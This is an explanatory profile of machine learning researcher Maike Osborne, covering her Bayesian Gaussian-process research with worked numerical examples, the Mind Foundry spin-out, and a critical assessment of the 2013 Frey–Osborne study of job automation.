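# Maike Osborne (published until 2026 as Michael A. Osborne): Oxford machine learning professor and Mind Foundry co-founder

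## Who is Maike Osborne, and what are her roles at Oxford and Mind Foundry?

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford and founded the company Mind Foundry with her colleague Stephen Roberts. Machine learning programs learn from data to make predictions or decisions. Osborne works on Bayesian machine learning, and her algorithms attach a probability to each answer so that users can judge how far to rely on it. Her most famous paper, written in 2013 with the economist Carl Frey, is about the share of American jobs that machines might be able to do. More recently, she has also worked on the governance of AI. She published as Michael A. Osborne until 2026.

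### Training

Osborne studied mathematics and physics before she turned to engineering. The fullest dated account is *Professor Michael A. Osborne*, a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. According to the foundation, she earned two degrees with first-class honours at the University of Western Australia, a BSc in pure mathematics and physics in 2002 and a BEng in mechanical engineering in 2005. She won prizes as the best final-year mathematics student and for the highest final-year marks in engineering. In 2004 she was an intern at the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation, where she ran laboratory experiments on materials that speed up chemical reactions under light. Her Oxford department's page, *Maike Osborne*, confirms both bachelor's degrees but omits the university and the years. Those details therefore rest on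 the foundation's biography, which appears to be adapted from a CV.

She then moved to Oxford for a DPhil, the University's name for a PhD, at New College under Roberts. In *Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Sequential Prediction, Optimisation and Quadrature*, Osborne (2010) developed algorithms for sensor networks and tested them on weather stations. The work was part of the ALADDIN (Autonomous Learning Agents for Decentralised Data and Information Systems) project, which the defence company BAE Systems funded jointly with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder.

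The thesis draws on nine joint papers, all co-written by Roberts. Osborne wrote that most of the theory was hers, though she shared some of it with Roman Garnett, who also ran most of the experiments and devised most of what was new in the papers on abrupt changes in data. She credited Roberts with advice, some data and some of the problems. The motivation to work on sensor networks came from Alex Rogers, a computer scientist who later succeeded her as head of an Oxford doctoral centre. In her acknowledgements she thanked Roberts for "complete academic freedom", and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom she never met, because "his writings changed my life".

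Osborne kept working with Roberts after her doctorate. Roberts (2011) presented the algorithms from Osborne's thesis in a January talk at Oxford's mathematics department. *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Osborne and colleagues, 2012) is a gentle introduction to the same family of methods for scientists whose data arrive over time. Two of its co-authors were astrophysicists. Osborne and Roberts also supervised doctoral students together, including Bewsher (2017), who thanked them both in *Gaussian Process Arc Lengths, Functional Regression and Applications* for letting his topic evolve.

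### Bayesian inference

Osborne took from Jaynes the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief. Bayesian inference means using the rules of probability to revise a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence, into a posterior, the belief held afterwards.

Suppose a weather sensor has a 10% chance of being faulty. A faulty sensor gives an odd reading 80% of the time, and a working one 5% of the time. If the sensor gives an odd reading, how likely is it to be faulty?

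Picture 1,000 such sensors. About 100 are faulty, and 80 of those give an odd reading. The other 900 are sound, and 45 of those give an odd reading too. That makes 125 odd readings, of which 80 come from faulty sensors, and 80 out of 125 is 64%. Bayes's rule does the same sum with probabilities:

P(fault | odd) = P(odd | fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(odd | fault) × P(fault) + P(odd | sound) × P(sound)]

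= (0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64

The posterior of 64% then becomes the prior for the next reading. A second odd reading raises the chance of a fault to about 97%, assuming that a sensor's successive readings are independent given its condition. If the first reading had been normal, the chance would have dropped from 10% to about 2%.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1% of sensors were faulty, the same odd reading would raise the chance of a fault to just 14%, and critics of Bayesian methods have long asked where such starting figures should come from. Osborne argued in the thesis that any two agents with exactly the same information should arrive at the same probability, so beliefs are subjective only in that people know different things. Other Bayesians, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, allow equally informed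 people to start from different priors.

Her practical reason for preferring the approach is safety. *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, a University of Oxford profile of her, presents Bayesian algorithms as more transparent and therefore safer where the stakes are high. In the sensor example, an engineer can inspect the 10%, the 80% and the 5%, and a result of 64% is a reason to take another reading before replacing anything. This protection depends on the quality of the inputs, since a badly wrong prior produces a badly wrong posterior that looks just as precise.

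### Posts at Oxford

Osborne has stayed at Oxford since her doctorate. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, she was a postdoctoral researcher from 2009 to 2012 in the Machine Learning Research Group, which Roberts leads, and worked first on mobile sensors and then on methods for future energy networks. She became an associate professor in the Department of Engineering Science in 2012 and a full professor in 2019. At one point her title was Dyson Associate Professor in Machine Learning, which appears on an undated University of Oxford page, *Showing articles associated with Michael Osborne*.

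Sources differ on her current rank. The heading of her department's page gives "Professor", while the biography beneath it gives "Associate Professor". The heading is the better guide, since the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Maike Osborne* and her Exeter College profile both list her as Professor of Machine Learning, and the department's biography is probably out of date. Both titles could also be right, because Oxford sometimes grants the title of full professor to people whose underlying post remains an associate professorship.

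Osborne is an Official Fellow of Exeter College, and St Peter's College lists her as a non-stipendiary lecturer. She is also a faculty member of the Oxford-Man Institute for Quantitative Finance. In January 2015 she joined the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across disciplines, as lead researcher on its Programme on Technology and Employment. She now co-directs the school's AI Governance Initiative.

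Osborne has won £10.6 million in research grants since 2012, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. That total includes grants on which she was one of several co-investigators, so the amount she directed herself must be smaller. She teaches undergraduates inference and an advanced course on probability.

### The AIMS doctoral centre

For several years Osborne also ran one of Oxford's main routes into AI research, the EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS). Such centres recruit doctoral students in yearly cohorts and teach them together before they start separate projects. AIMS dates from 2014, and the Departments of Engineering Science and Computer Science share it. Roberts oversaw the application for government funding and became the first director, according to Somerville College's *Somerville professor wins government funding for new Oxford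 doctoral training centre*.

The AIMS CDT's premise is that AI research concentrates on new component algorithms and produces too few people who can build whole systems around them. Its students therefore study machine learning, the core subject, alongside robotics and vision, cyber-physical systems (networks of sensors and devices that act on the world), and control and verification, which covers automated ways of checking that software meets its requirements. The centre ran sixteen taught modules in 2024/25, from signal processing to cooperative AI. At the end of the first year, students also do two short projects in different laboratories, so they can try out a supervisor before committing to one.

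EPSRC provides the centre's core funding and has renewed it once, with the computer scientist Niki Trigoni as lead investigator, according to the University of Oxford's *New Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS)*. Companies also sponsor students and offer internships. In the AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2019/20*, Osborne and Rogers reported more than 200 applications for about a dozen places. Applications passed 250 in 2023/24 and 300 in 2024/25, so if the intake has stayed near a dozen, roughly one applicant in twenty-five now gets a place.

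Osborne signed that 2019/20 review as director, so she had taken over from Roberts by 2020. She was still director in the AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2023/2024*. The AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2024/2025* lists Alex Rogers, until then her co-director, as director, and Rogers describes himself as the current director in *Prof. Alex Rogers*. ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne*, a short entry from the Oxford branch of a European network of AI researchers, still lists her as director but is evidently out of date.

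Her own course for the centre is "Data, Estimation and Inference". It begins with probability theory and calculations like the one in the sensor example. Then it compares Bayesian inference with maximum likelihood, a method that selects the explanation that makes the data most probable and ignores priors. In the sensor's case, maximum likelihood would give the answer "faulty", since 80% is more than 5%. The course goes on to decision theory, which turns probabilities into choices, and to Gaussian processes, the main tool of her thesis. One student in the 2019 cohort liked the assignment because it forced people to understand every part of a Gaussian process. She also continues to publish with researchers from the centre. The AIMS CDT's *Publications* includes a 2026 conference paper of hers on training software agents purely from recorded data.

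### Mind Foundry

Mind Foundry grew out of work that Roberts's research group was already doing for industry. Oxford University Innovation introduced it as a spin-out, a company formed to commercialise university research, in *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* on 16 February 2016. It had raised £1.2 million in seed funding from private investors, the University's Isis Fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation. Its first chief executive was David Pool, who came from two data analytics companies. Osborne and Roberts kept their university posts.

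The software was meant to handle problems that otherwise needed a team of data scientists, or that nobody could yet solve. Data scientists spend much of their time on trial and error, choosing a model, adjusting its settings, running it and starting again. Bayesian optimisation, one of Osborne's specialities, uses a probabilistic model to choose each trial, so it finds good settings in fewer trials. Exeter College credits this work with underpinning recent advances in automated machine learning, in which software does much of the trial and error. Osborne stressed speed in 2016. She expected the company's customers to act on predictions while their data were still coming in, and gave high-frequency trading and early warnings of faults in industrial machinery as examples.

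Oxford University Innovation named BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and the Australian energy company Santos as users of the techniques. Mind Foundry was only just starting, so these firms had presumably learned of them through the research group's consulting. BAE Systems had already helped to pay for Osborne's doctoral project. The firms' use of the techniques is decent evidence that industry wanted the research, but weaker evidence about Mind Foundry's product, which was still in development.

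Mind Foundry has changed its pitch since then. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a tool that anyone could use to solve business problems, whatever their technical ability. The company now offers "responsible AI for high-stakes applications" and organises its work around particular industries.

Insurance is the best documented of them. In March 2023 Mind Foundry opened a research laboratory in Oxford with the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa and its European arm, with which it had already worked on safe driving and automation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* lists the lab's five research areas as mobility, autonomous driving, the future of insurance, climate, and health. Osborne and Roberts joined the lab's advisory board, alongside Oxford professors of biology, mathematics, computer science and engineering. At the opening, Osborne said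 that "most AI is not yet up to the task" because it was not trustworthy, reliable or responsible. Aioi became an industry partner of the AIMS centre in 2023/24, while Osborne was still the centre's director, and Mind Foundry supplied a speaker for its seminars the same year.

Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* includes separate general managers for infrastructure and defence. Tom Bartley, a civil engineer by training, runs the infrastructure business, which promotes AI-assisted inspections to local authorities. Osborne has taken a particular interest in this field, where she thinks many AI methods can fail in too many ways to be fit for use. Al Bowman, who served in the armed forces, runs defence and national security. The company also mentions work on sonar signals and on software that runs aboard satellites, but does not name customers.

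Osborne is a co-founder of Mind Foundry and its Chief Science Officer, a title Roberts also holds. The Lifeboat Foundation calls her a scientific adviser, which may be an earlier title or a looser description of the same role. Others manage the company from day to day. Jiro Okochi, who founded the treasury software firm Reval in 1999, is chairman and interim chief executive, and Lindsay Chadwick is chief operating officer. The Lifeboat Foundation puts the company's staff at 60. The University of Oxford, in its profile of Osborne, puts it at 76, but most of that profile seems to date from about 2023, and the number may well have changed since.

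It is difficult for an outsider to tell how well Mind Foundry's products work. The company claims to calibrate qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, "100 times faster than all previous techniques", but it doesn't describe a test, list the techniques it beat or explain how it measured the time. Its claim to recognise malaria-carrying mosquitoes by the sound of their wings has more support, because Davide Zilli, who now manages the consulting business, worked on that problem in the Oxford research group before he joined. Even so, research on mosquito acoustics does not establish how accurate a commercial system is in the field. A 2024 conference paper on short-term weather forecasting by an AIMS student, a Mind Foundry employee and Roberts is evidence that the company takes part in publishable research, but it has little bearing on what customers get.

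The insurance work would be the easiest to check. When the University of Oxford announced the laboratory, it credited the earlier collaboration with "improvements in safe driving and automation" but gave no figures. Aioi must know how often its policyholders crash, and comparing drivers with and without the software would largely settle whether it makes driving safer. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

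## What did her research in Bayesian machine learning contribute?

Osborne's research is easier to judge than Mind Foundry's products because she and her co-authors published their tests in detail. Much of her research grew out of a practical problem in her thesis, how to get reliable predictions from a network of weather sensors. To solve it, she needed ways to choose measurements and estimate difficult integrals, and both led to wider work on numerical computing.

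### The weather stations

The network has four stations on the south coast of England, named Bramblemet, Sotonmet, Cambermet and Chimet. They measure tide height, wind speed and air temperature, among other things, and transmit a reading every five minutes. Transmission sometimes fails, for example when the storms that make the readings interesting cut the wireless link. The stations are within a few tens of kilometres of each other, so their readings tend to rise and fall together, but the same tide or weather front reaches some of them later than others. A sensor can also stick at one value, develop a constant offset or drift slowly from the true value.

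### Gaussian processes

Osborne handled all of these problems with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of points, the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. The user specifies a mean function μ(x), which is the best guess before any data arrive, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at two points go together. Given readings y at points X, the prediction at a new point x* has

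mean: m(x*) = μ(x*) + k(x*, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

variance: v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x*)

where K is the matrix of covariances between the points already observed. For noisy readings, the noise variance is added along the diagonal of K.

In an example with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a covariance of exp(−d²/2) between points a distance d apart, a noiseless sensor reads 2. One unit away, the covariance with that reading is exp(−½) ≈ 0.61, so the predicted mean is 0.61 × 2 ≈ 1.21 and the variance is 1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63. Two units away, the mean falls to 0.27 and the variance rises to 0.98, close to its prior value of 1. With the covariance function fixed, the variance depends on where the reading is taken, not on its value, so one can work out how informative a measurement would be before taking it.

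The covariance function has its own settings, such as how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Osborne averaged the predictions from many settings, weighting each by how well it explained the data, rather than taking the common shortcut of using only the settings that fit best. The margin of error therefore included uncertainty about the model. To keep this fast enough for live use, she reused earlier calculations whenever a reading arrived, so the computation per update grew with the square of the number of stored readings instead of the cube. With 100 stored readings and 100 settings, an update took 0.22 seconds.

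The hardest test was a five-day record of tide heights that included a northerly gale, which caused an unusually low tide and cut the connection to some sensors. A joint model of all four stations had a root mean squared error (a typical size of error) of 9.2 millimetres, against 21 millimetres for four separate Gaussian processes. When Bramblemet's readings were missing, the joint model used low readings from Chimet to lower its estimate for Bramblemet. The model also inferred that the tide reached Cambermet about ten minutes late, a plausible delay because the water reaches it through narrow channels.

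A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, had an error of 390 kilometres on the same tides. The filter had evidently broken down, so this result is weak evidence of how Kalman filters perform in general. The air temperature test is a fairer comparison, with errors of 0.74°C for the joint model and 0.92°C for the filter.

Osborne also let the algorithm decide when to take a reading, with a fixed penalty for each one. For tides, it took 297 readings using separate models for each station and 192 using a joint model, only nine of them from Cambermet. For wind speed, it took 454 with separate models and 451 with the joint model. The joint model saves readings only where those from one station help predict those from another, and wind speeds at the different stations were barely correlated.

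### Changepoints and faults

After a changepoint, an abrupt shift in the behaviour of a data stream, an ordinary Gaussian process keeps making confident predictions from data that no longer apply. The thesis addresses this by modifying the covariance function. In the most drastic version, the covariance between any point before the changepoint and any point after it is zero, so old readings stop influencing new predictions. Milder versions change only the speed or size of the fluctuations.

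Nobody knows in advance when the change will come, so the algorithm treats its date as another unknown setting and averages over the possible dates. The weights on those dates also show when the change probably happened. The covariance functions are mostly Garnett's work, and Osborne developed the theory for averaging over the dates and handling faulty sensors. If a sensor sticks, the algorithm ignores its readings until the fault ends and relies on the usual tidal pattern. A constant offset does less harm, because the algorithm can estimate it and still use the readings.

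In records of the Nile's lowest water levels from AD 622 to 1284, the method located a change around 720 to 722, shortly after a new measuring device was built in 715. In the Dow Jones share index for 1972 to 1975, it located changes close to the dates of the OPEC oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation. Researchers had already used both records to test changepoint methods, so these results are mainly a sanity check. A comparison on 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well is more informative. The Gaussian process had an error of 2,510 units, against 3,520 for a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the data switch between a few hidden states.

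### Choosing the next trial

Osborne and Garnett developed Gaussian process global optimisation (GPGO), a form of Bayesian optimisation, for questions about sensor networks that take a long time to answer by experiment. For example, an operator might have to wait a month to find out how well one arrangement of sensors works.

Suppose we want the lowest value of a function, and the lowest found so far is η. The Gaussian process predicts that a trial at x will return a value with mean m and variance C. A result below η becomes the new best value, and otherwise η stands. Averaging over the possible results gives the expected best value after the trial:

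Λ(x) = η + (m − η) Φ(η; m, C) − C N(η; m, C)

Φ is the probability that the result falls below η, and N is the height of the bell curve at η. The algorithm runs its next trial wherever Λ is lowest.

Suppose the lowest value found so far is 1, and lower is better. A candidate close to an earlier trial has a predicted mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the expected best value after trying it is 0.96. A candidate in an unexplored region has a worse mean, 1.5, but a standard deviation of 1, so the expected best value after trying it is 0.80. The algorithm tries the second candidate because a good result there could be a large improvement, while a bad result wastes only that trial.

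Donald Jones and colleagues had published much the same formula in 1998, under the name expected improvement. Osborne wrote that theirs was slightly different and dimensionally invalid, but the two agree if the density in the earlier formula is taken to be that of a standard normal distribution. GPGO is more original in averaging over settings and in being able to plan several trials ahead. She also extended it to noisy functions.

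Garnett tested GPGO on sixteen noiseless problems, allowing ten trials per dimension. Scores ran from 0, for no improvement on the first trial, to 1, for finding the true optimum. The plain version of GPGO averaged 0.705, compared with 0.610 for EGO (the algorithm of Jones and colleagues), 0.604 for DIRECT and 0.593 for a method based on radial basis functions.

Much of that lead comes from three of the sixteen problems, all variants of the Shekel function, on which GPGO did far better than the others. Without them, GPGO averages 0.735 and DIRECT 0.722. The thesis counts GPGO as best or joint best on thirteen problems, but that count uses the best of several versions for each problem. The plain version is best or joint best on nine. With noise, GPGO equalled or beat two other competitors in 29 of 42 tests, though it made no progress on one function that a rival nearly solved.

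GPGO is also slower than EGO, by a factor of roughly the number of settings it averages over, and planning two trials ahead makes it thousands of times slower still. The extra computing time is reasonable when each trial takes a month but not when it takes a second.

In the most realistic test, the algorithm chose five of fifty British weather stations from which to predict the daily maximum temperature at all fifty. It could try about thirteen of the 2,118,760 possible combinations a year. Its choices gave an average error of 2.70°C over ten test years, compared with 2.94°C for the best of a series of random choices. A third method picked stations by how much information they were expected to provide about the rest. The thesis gives that method's average error as 2.83°C, but the ten yearly figures average 3.03°C, which would make it worse than random selection.

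### Estimating integrals

Averaging over settings means calculating an integral, and these integrals rarely have an exact solution. The usual method, Monte Carlo, draws samples at random and averages them. Osborne objected to this on principle, arguing that choosing where to sample is a decision and that a random choice is very unlikely to be the best one. A simple Monte Carlo average also doesn't account for where the samples fell, so two samples at almost the same point both get full weight, although the second adds almost no information.

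She built instead on Bayesian quadrature, which the statistician Anthony O'Hagan had set out in 1991. To estimate Z = ∫ f(φ) p(φ) dφ, one places a Gaussian process with prior mean zero on f and evaluates f at a few points. The integral then has a Gaussian posterior with

mean: zᵀ K⁻¹ f

variance: c − zᵀ K⁻¹ z

In the first formula, f is the list of values obtained, and K is again the matrix of covariances between the sample points. Each entry of z is the covariance between the integral and one sample, zᵢ = ∫ k(φ, φᵢ) p(φ) dφ. The constant c is the variance of the integral before any sampling, c = ∬ k(φ, φ′) p(φ) p(φ′) dφ dφ′. The best samples minimize the posterior variance.

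With the same covariance function as before and a standard bell curve for p, the variance starts at 0.58. One sample at the centre of the curve cuts it to 0.08. A sample two units from the centre lowers it only to 0.51, because little of the integral's weight lies there.

A drawback of simple Bayesian quadrature is that this variance does not depend on the values of f, so the method keeps spreading samples evenly even after one has landed on a high peak. Osborne's own method, sampling for Bayesian quadrature (SBQ), takes the values into account. It also handles the ratio of two related integrals that prediction requires. As data arrive, it adds the sample that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most and drops the least useful one.

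In ten artificial problems with only seven samples for each estimate, SBQ's average error was 48%, compared with 113% for a method that used only the best-fitting settings and 121% for hybrid Monte Carlo, a version of Monte Carlo that follows the slope of the function. An error of 48% is still large, and seven samples is very few for Monte Carlo, which normally uses thousands. On real weather data, SBQ narrowly beat the best-fit method in one wind-speed test and narrowly lost to it in the other. Hybrid Monte Carlo's wind-speed errors were about two and a half times SBQ's in one test and four times in the other. All three methods tied on air temperature.

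### Probabilistic numerics

Bayesian quadrature treats the answer to a calculation as an unknown quantity and each evaluation as evidence about it. Probabilistic numerics extends this idea to other numerical tasks, such as solving equations. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) traces the idea's philosophical foundations to four papers published between 1972 and 1992, and Henri Poincaré seems to have proposed something similar in the nineteenth century.

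Osborne helped to turn probabilistic numerics into an organised field. In 2015, Philipp Hennig (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen), Osborne and Mark Girolami (University of Warwick) published *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, which they described as "a call to arms". They collected results showing that several classic numerical methods are implicitly Bayesian. The trapezoid rule, for example, estimates the area under a curve by joining points on it with straight lines. Its answer is exactly the posterior mean under a certain Gaussian process prior over continuous but jagged functions. Similar results hold for conjugate gradients, a method for large systems of linear equations, and for the Runge–Kutta methods for differential equations.

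Even when a probabilistic method gives the same answer as ordinary software, it is useful because its probability distribution can be passed on to the next calculation. A scientist could then trace the uncertainty in a final result to the step that caused it. Ordinary software also estimates its own errors, but mainly to decide when to stop. Hennig and colleagues also showed that one calculation can speed up the next. To remove blur from astronomical images, they solved forty related sets of equations in a row and carried over what they had learned each time. Later runs started with errors about ten times smaller than if each had begun from scratch.

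The main objection is that such an error estimate is reliable only if the prior suits the problem. In an example from the 2015 paper, a prior for smooth functions gave sensible error estimates on a smooth curve. On a jagged curve, the same prior gave estimates that were far too small, while the trapezoid rule's prior gave accurate ones. A user who trusted the first prior's estimates there would have been worse off than one with no estimate. Finding a suitable prior also takes extra computation, and the paper leaves open how far that could be reduced.

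They replied that numerical problems are unusual because the computer has the function's source code, which describes it completely. Software can in principle check whether a function is smooth, whereas a scientist can't look up the equation behind the weather. On computing time, they cited a test with simulated data on stars and their planets, which required a 19-dimensional integral. A Bayesian quadrature method reached a precise answer in much less actual running time than two Monte Carlo methods.

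The answer is fair for problems of that kind. The test integrand was smooth and always positive, and the method's prior used both facts. The paper acknowledges that Monte Carlo is more robust when a function is very irregular. The reply about source code is weaker, because automatic checks of this sort were mostly a hope for the future in 2015.

Others then worked on the foundations. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017), Cockayne, Oates and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked clear statistical principles, and set out general conditions under which such methods are well defined, including when several run in sequence. *ProbNum* (2021) introduced a free Python library of the methods and described it as a first step towards carrying uncertainty through chains of computations.

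*Probabilistic Numerics* (2022), a 410-page textbook by Hennig, Osborne and Kersting, brought the subject together. Girolami congratulated them on "this definitive volume", though as a co-author of the 2015 paper he was not a neutral judge. The reviewer in Chance's *Book Reviews 36.4* called the book's message important and remembered the statistician Persi Diaconis making similar appeals in the 1980s.

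### Uses in science

According to the University of Oxford, Osborne's algorithms have helped to find planets in distant solar systems and enabled self-driving cars to detect when roadworks may have made their maps wrong. She has also applied these methods to crystallography and pigeon navigation.

Bayesian methods suit batteries because battery ageing is too complex to model easily from physics and owners need to know how far to trust a forecast. Richardson, Osborne and Howey (2017), in *Gaussian process regression for forecasting battery state of health*, used records of how lithium-ion cells lost capacity with each charging cycle to forecast both their near-future capacity and their remaining useful life. Suppose such a model predicts that a battery will have 82% of its original capacity after another hundred cycles, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the owner replaces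 batteries at 80%, there is about a 16% chance that this one will need replacing by then, a risk that the 82% forecast alone would not show.

Other researchers have followed her work on quantum devices. A quantum dot is a tiny region of semiconductor that can hold single electrons, and it works only when the voltages on several electrodes are right. Finding the right voltages by hand is slow. Osborne helped develop the search algorithm in *Machine learning enables completely automatic tuning of a quantum device faster than human experts* (2020). Physicists at Oxford and elsewhere planned and ran the experiments.

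Researchers were still building on that work five years later. *Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control* (2025) cites it alongside a 2021 paper, also co-written by Osborne, that used deep reinforcement learning to measure quantum devices efficiently. *Rapid Autotuning of a SiGe Quantum Dot into the Single-Electron Regime* (2025) also cites it, along with several neural-network systems. Automatic tuning has clearly become popular, but Gaussian processes are now one of several ways to do it.

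## What did the 2013 study of jobs and automation find, and has it held up?

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), Osborne's best-known paper, used a Gaussian process to estimate that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Economists already had a theory that computers take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and leave the rest to people. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had made this theory out of date. In 2004 two economists had given a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules, but by 2010 Google had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne argued that with enough data, machines could do almost any task not blocked by a few remaining engineering obstacles.

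### How they reached 47%

Their data came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. They matched it to 2010 employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, or 97% of the total.

Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, choosing the ones they felt surest about. For each occupation, they read the job description and asked whether existing equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data. Occupations that were fully automatable got a 1 and the rest got a 0. Of the 70, 37 got a 1.

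They then picked nine O*NET characteristics to represent the obstacles to automation. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two represent creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four represent social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). O*NET rates most of these by level. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly a medium level and open-heart surgery a high level.

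A Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 examples how the labels varied with the nine ratings. It inferred a hidden score f for each occupation, with a margin of uncertainty, and converted scores into probabilities with the formula

P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.85 gives 70% and 2.75 gives 94%. The prior mean was 0, so an occupation unlike any of the 70 hand-labelled ones would get about 50%. The classifier also allowed for errors in those labels, so its prediction could differ from them.

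To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, using 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time on average (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.894). Guessing would score 50%, and a simpler linear model scored 83%. But this test only measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, so it could not show whether they had misjudged what machines could do.

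Finally, they called an occupation high risk if its probability was at least 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. Most workers in transport, office support and production were at high risk, as were many in sales and services. Management, education, health care, science and the arts were mostly at low risk. The probability was 0.94 for paralegals and 0.035 for lawyers. Risk was generally higher in occupations with lower pay and fewer graduates, whereas computers had until then mainly displaced middle-income jobs.

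### What the 47% means

The 47% is the share of employment in occupations above the cut-off, about 65 million jobs. It is not a forecast of unemployment, because Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and the creation of new jobs.

The study counts all the jobs in an occupation as high-risk if the occupation's probability of being automatable is above a cut-off, so the total is not an expected number of lost jobs. Suppose that two occupations employ 100 people each and have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.69. Only the first is above the cut-off, so the method counts 100 jobs at high risk. The expected number of automatable jobs is 94 + 69 = 163, and employers might still choose to keep all of them.

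The study gave light truck and delivery drivers a score of 0.69. The researchers had labelled these drivers automatable, but the classifier put them just below the cut-off, so they are not part of the 47%. A cut-off of 0.65 would have included them. Maids and housekeeping cleaners also scored 0.69, although the researchers had labelled them not automatable. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled automatable scored below the cut-off, including surveyors at 0.38.

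The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the share with slightly different employment data and got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9.

The two authors were less clear about timing. In 2013 they wrote that high-risk jobs could be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They therefore went too far in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) when they insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and said nothing about the pace of automation. Frey has also called the work "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" in the New Statesman.

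### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The main criticism is that an occupation consists of many tasks, and machines usually take over some of them without replacing the whole job. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn pointed out that tasks also differ among people with the same job title. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the 2013 study, yet only 24% of them have jobs that involve neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whose probability was 92%, the share is 4%.

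Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They gave each American worker the 2013 probabilities for his or her occupation. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker had several possible probabilities, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the weight on each until the results settled. They then estimated how the probability varied with a worker's tasks, education, income, sex and other characteristics, and used these estimates to predict a new probability for each person. Only 9% of American workers had a new probability of 70% or higher. Across 21 countries, that share also averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

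Osborne and Frey replied that differences within an occupation are probably small, since a cashier or taxi driver does much the same job everywhere. Where tasks vary, they expected firms to simplify them to suit the machine, as farms did for tractors. They also objected to the use of personal characteristics, which would make a taxi driver with a PhD seem less likely to be replaced by self-driving cars than a colleague who does the same work without one.

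They made similar criticisms of a later OECD study that put 14% of jobs at high risk. That study left out demographic variables, but its linear model reproduced the hand labels less accurately than theirs did. It also put the median job's probability of automation at 48%, which is hard to reconcile with the reassuring 14% figure.

The objection about personal characteristics is strong. The claim that jobs hardly vary is weaker, because they supported it with examples rather than data. They also cited waiters, whom the researchers had labelled not automatable but the classifier had scored at 0.94. They argued that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the classifier right. One chain shows only that some restaurants can operate without waiters, not that the whole occupation can be automated.

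Coelli and Borland, who also criticize the 2013 study, offer a better explanation for the low estimate. They attribute most of the gap between 47% and 9% to the survey's broad occupational groups rather than to differences between workers in the same job. If half the workers in a group have a 0.95 probability of automation and half have 0.30, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them, everyone gets about 0.63. The share above 0.7 then drops from half to zero without any change in the work. The bundle-of-tasks criticism is right that whole occupations rarely disappear at once, but the 9% is a poor measure of how much this matters.

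### The labels and the employment record

All of these estimates depend on the same 70 hand labels. Coelli and Borland doubted that the machine learning researchers knew the jobs well enough to label them. Accountants and auditors got a 1, for example, although their work includes interpreting records and giving advice. The objection was reasonable in 2019, but it is somewhat weaker now that language models can do both.

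Their point about dexterity is harder to answer. Frey and Osborne had called dexterity an obstacle to automation, yet the average manual dexterity rating was 36 in their high-risk group and 22 in their low-risk group. This is probably because manual jobs tend to need less originality and social skill, so the classifier associated dexterity with automation.

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7% and the others by about 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the full range of probabilities, occupations with higher ones clearly grew more slowly, but most of that relationship disappeared once they allowed for the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% for other kinds of work. The number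 of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation with a probability of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

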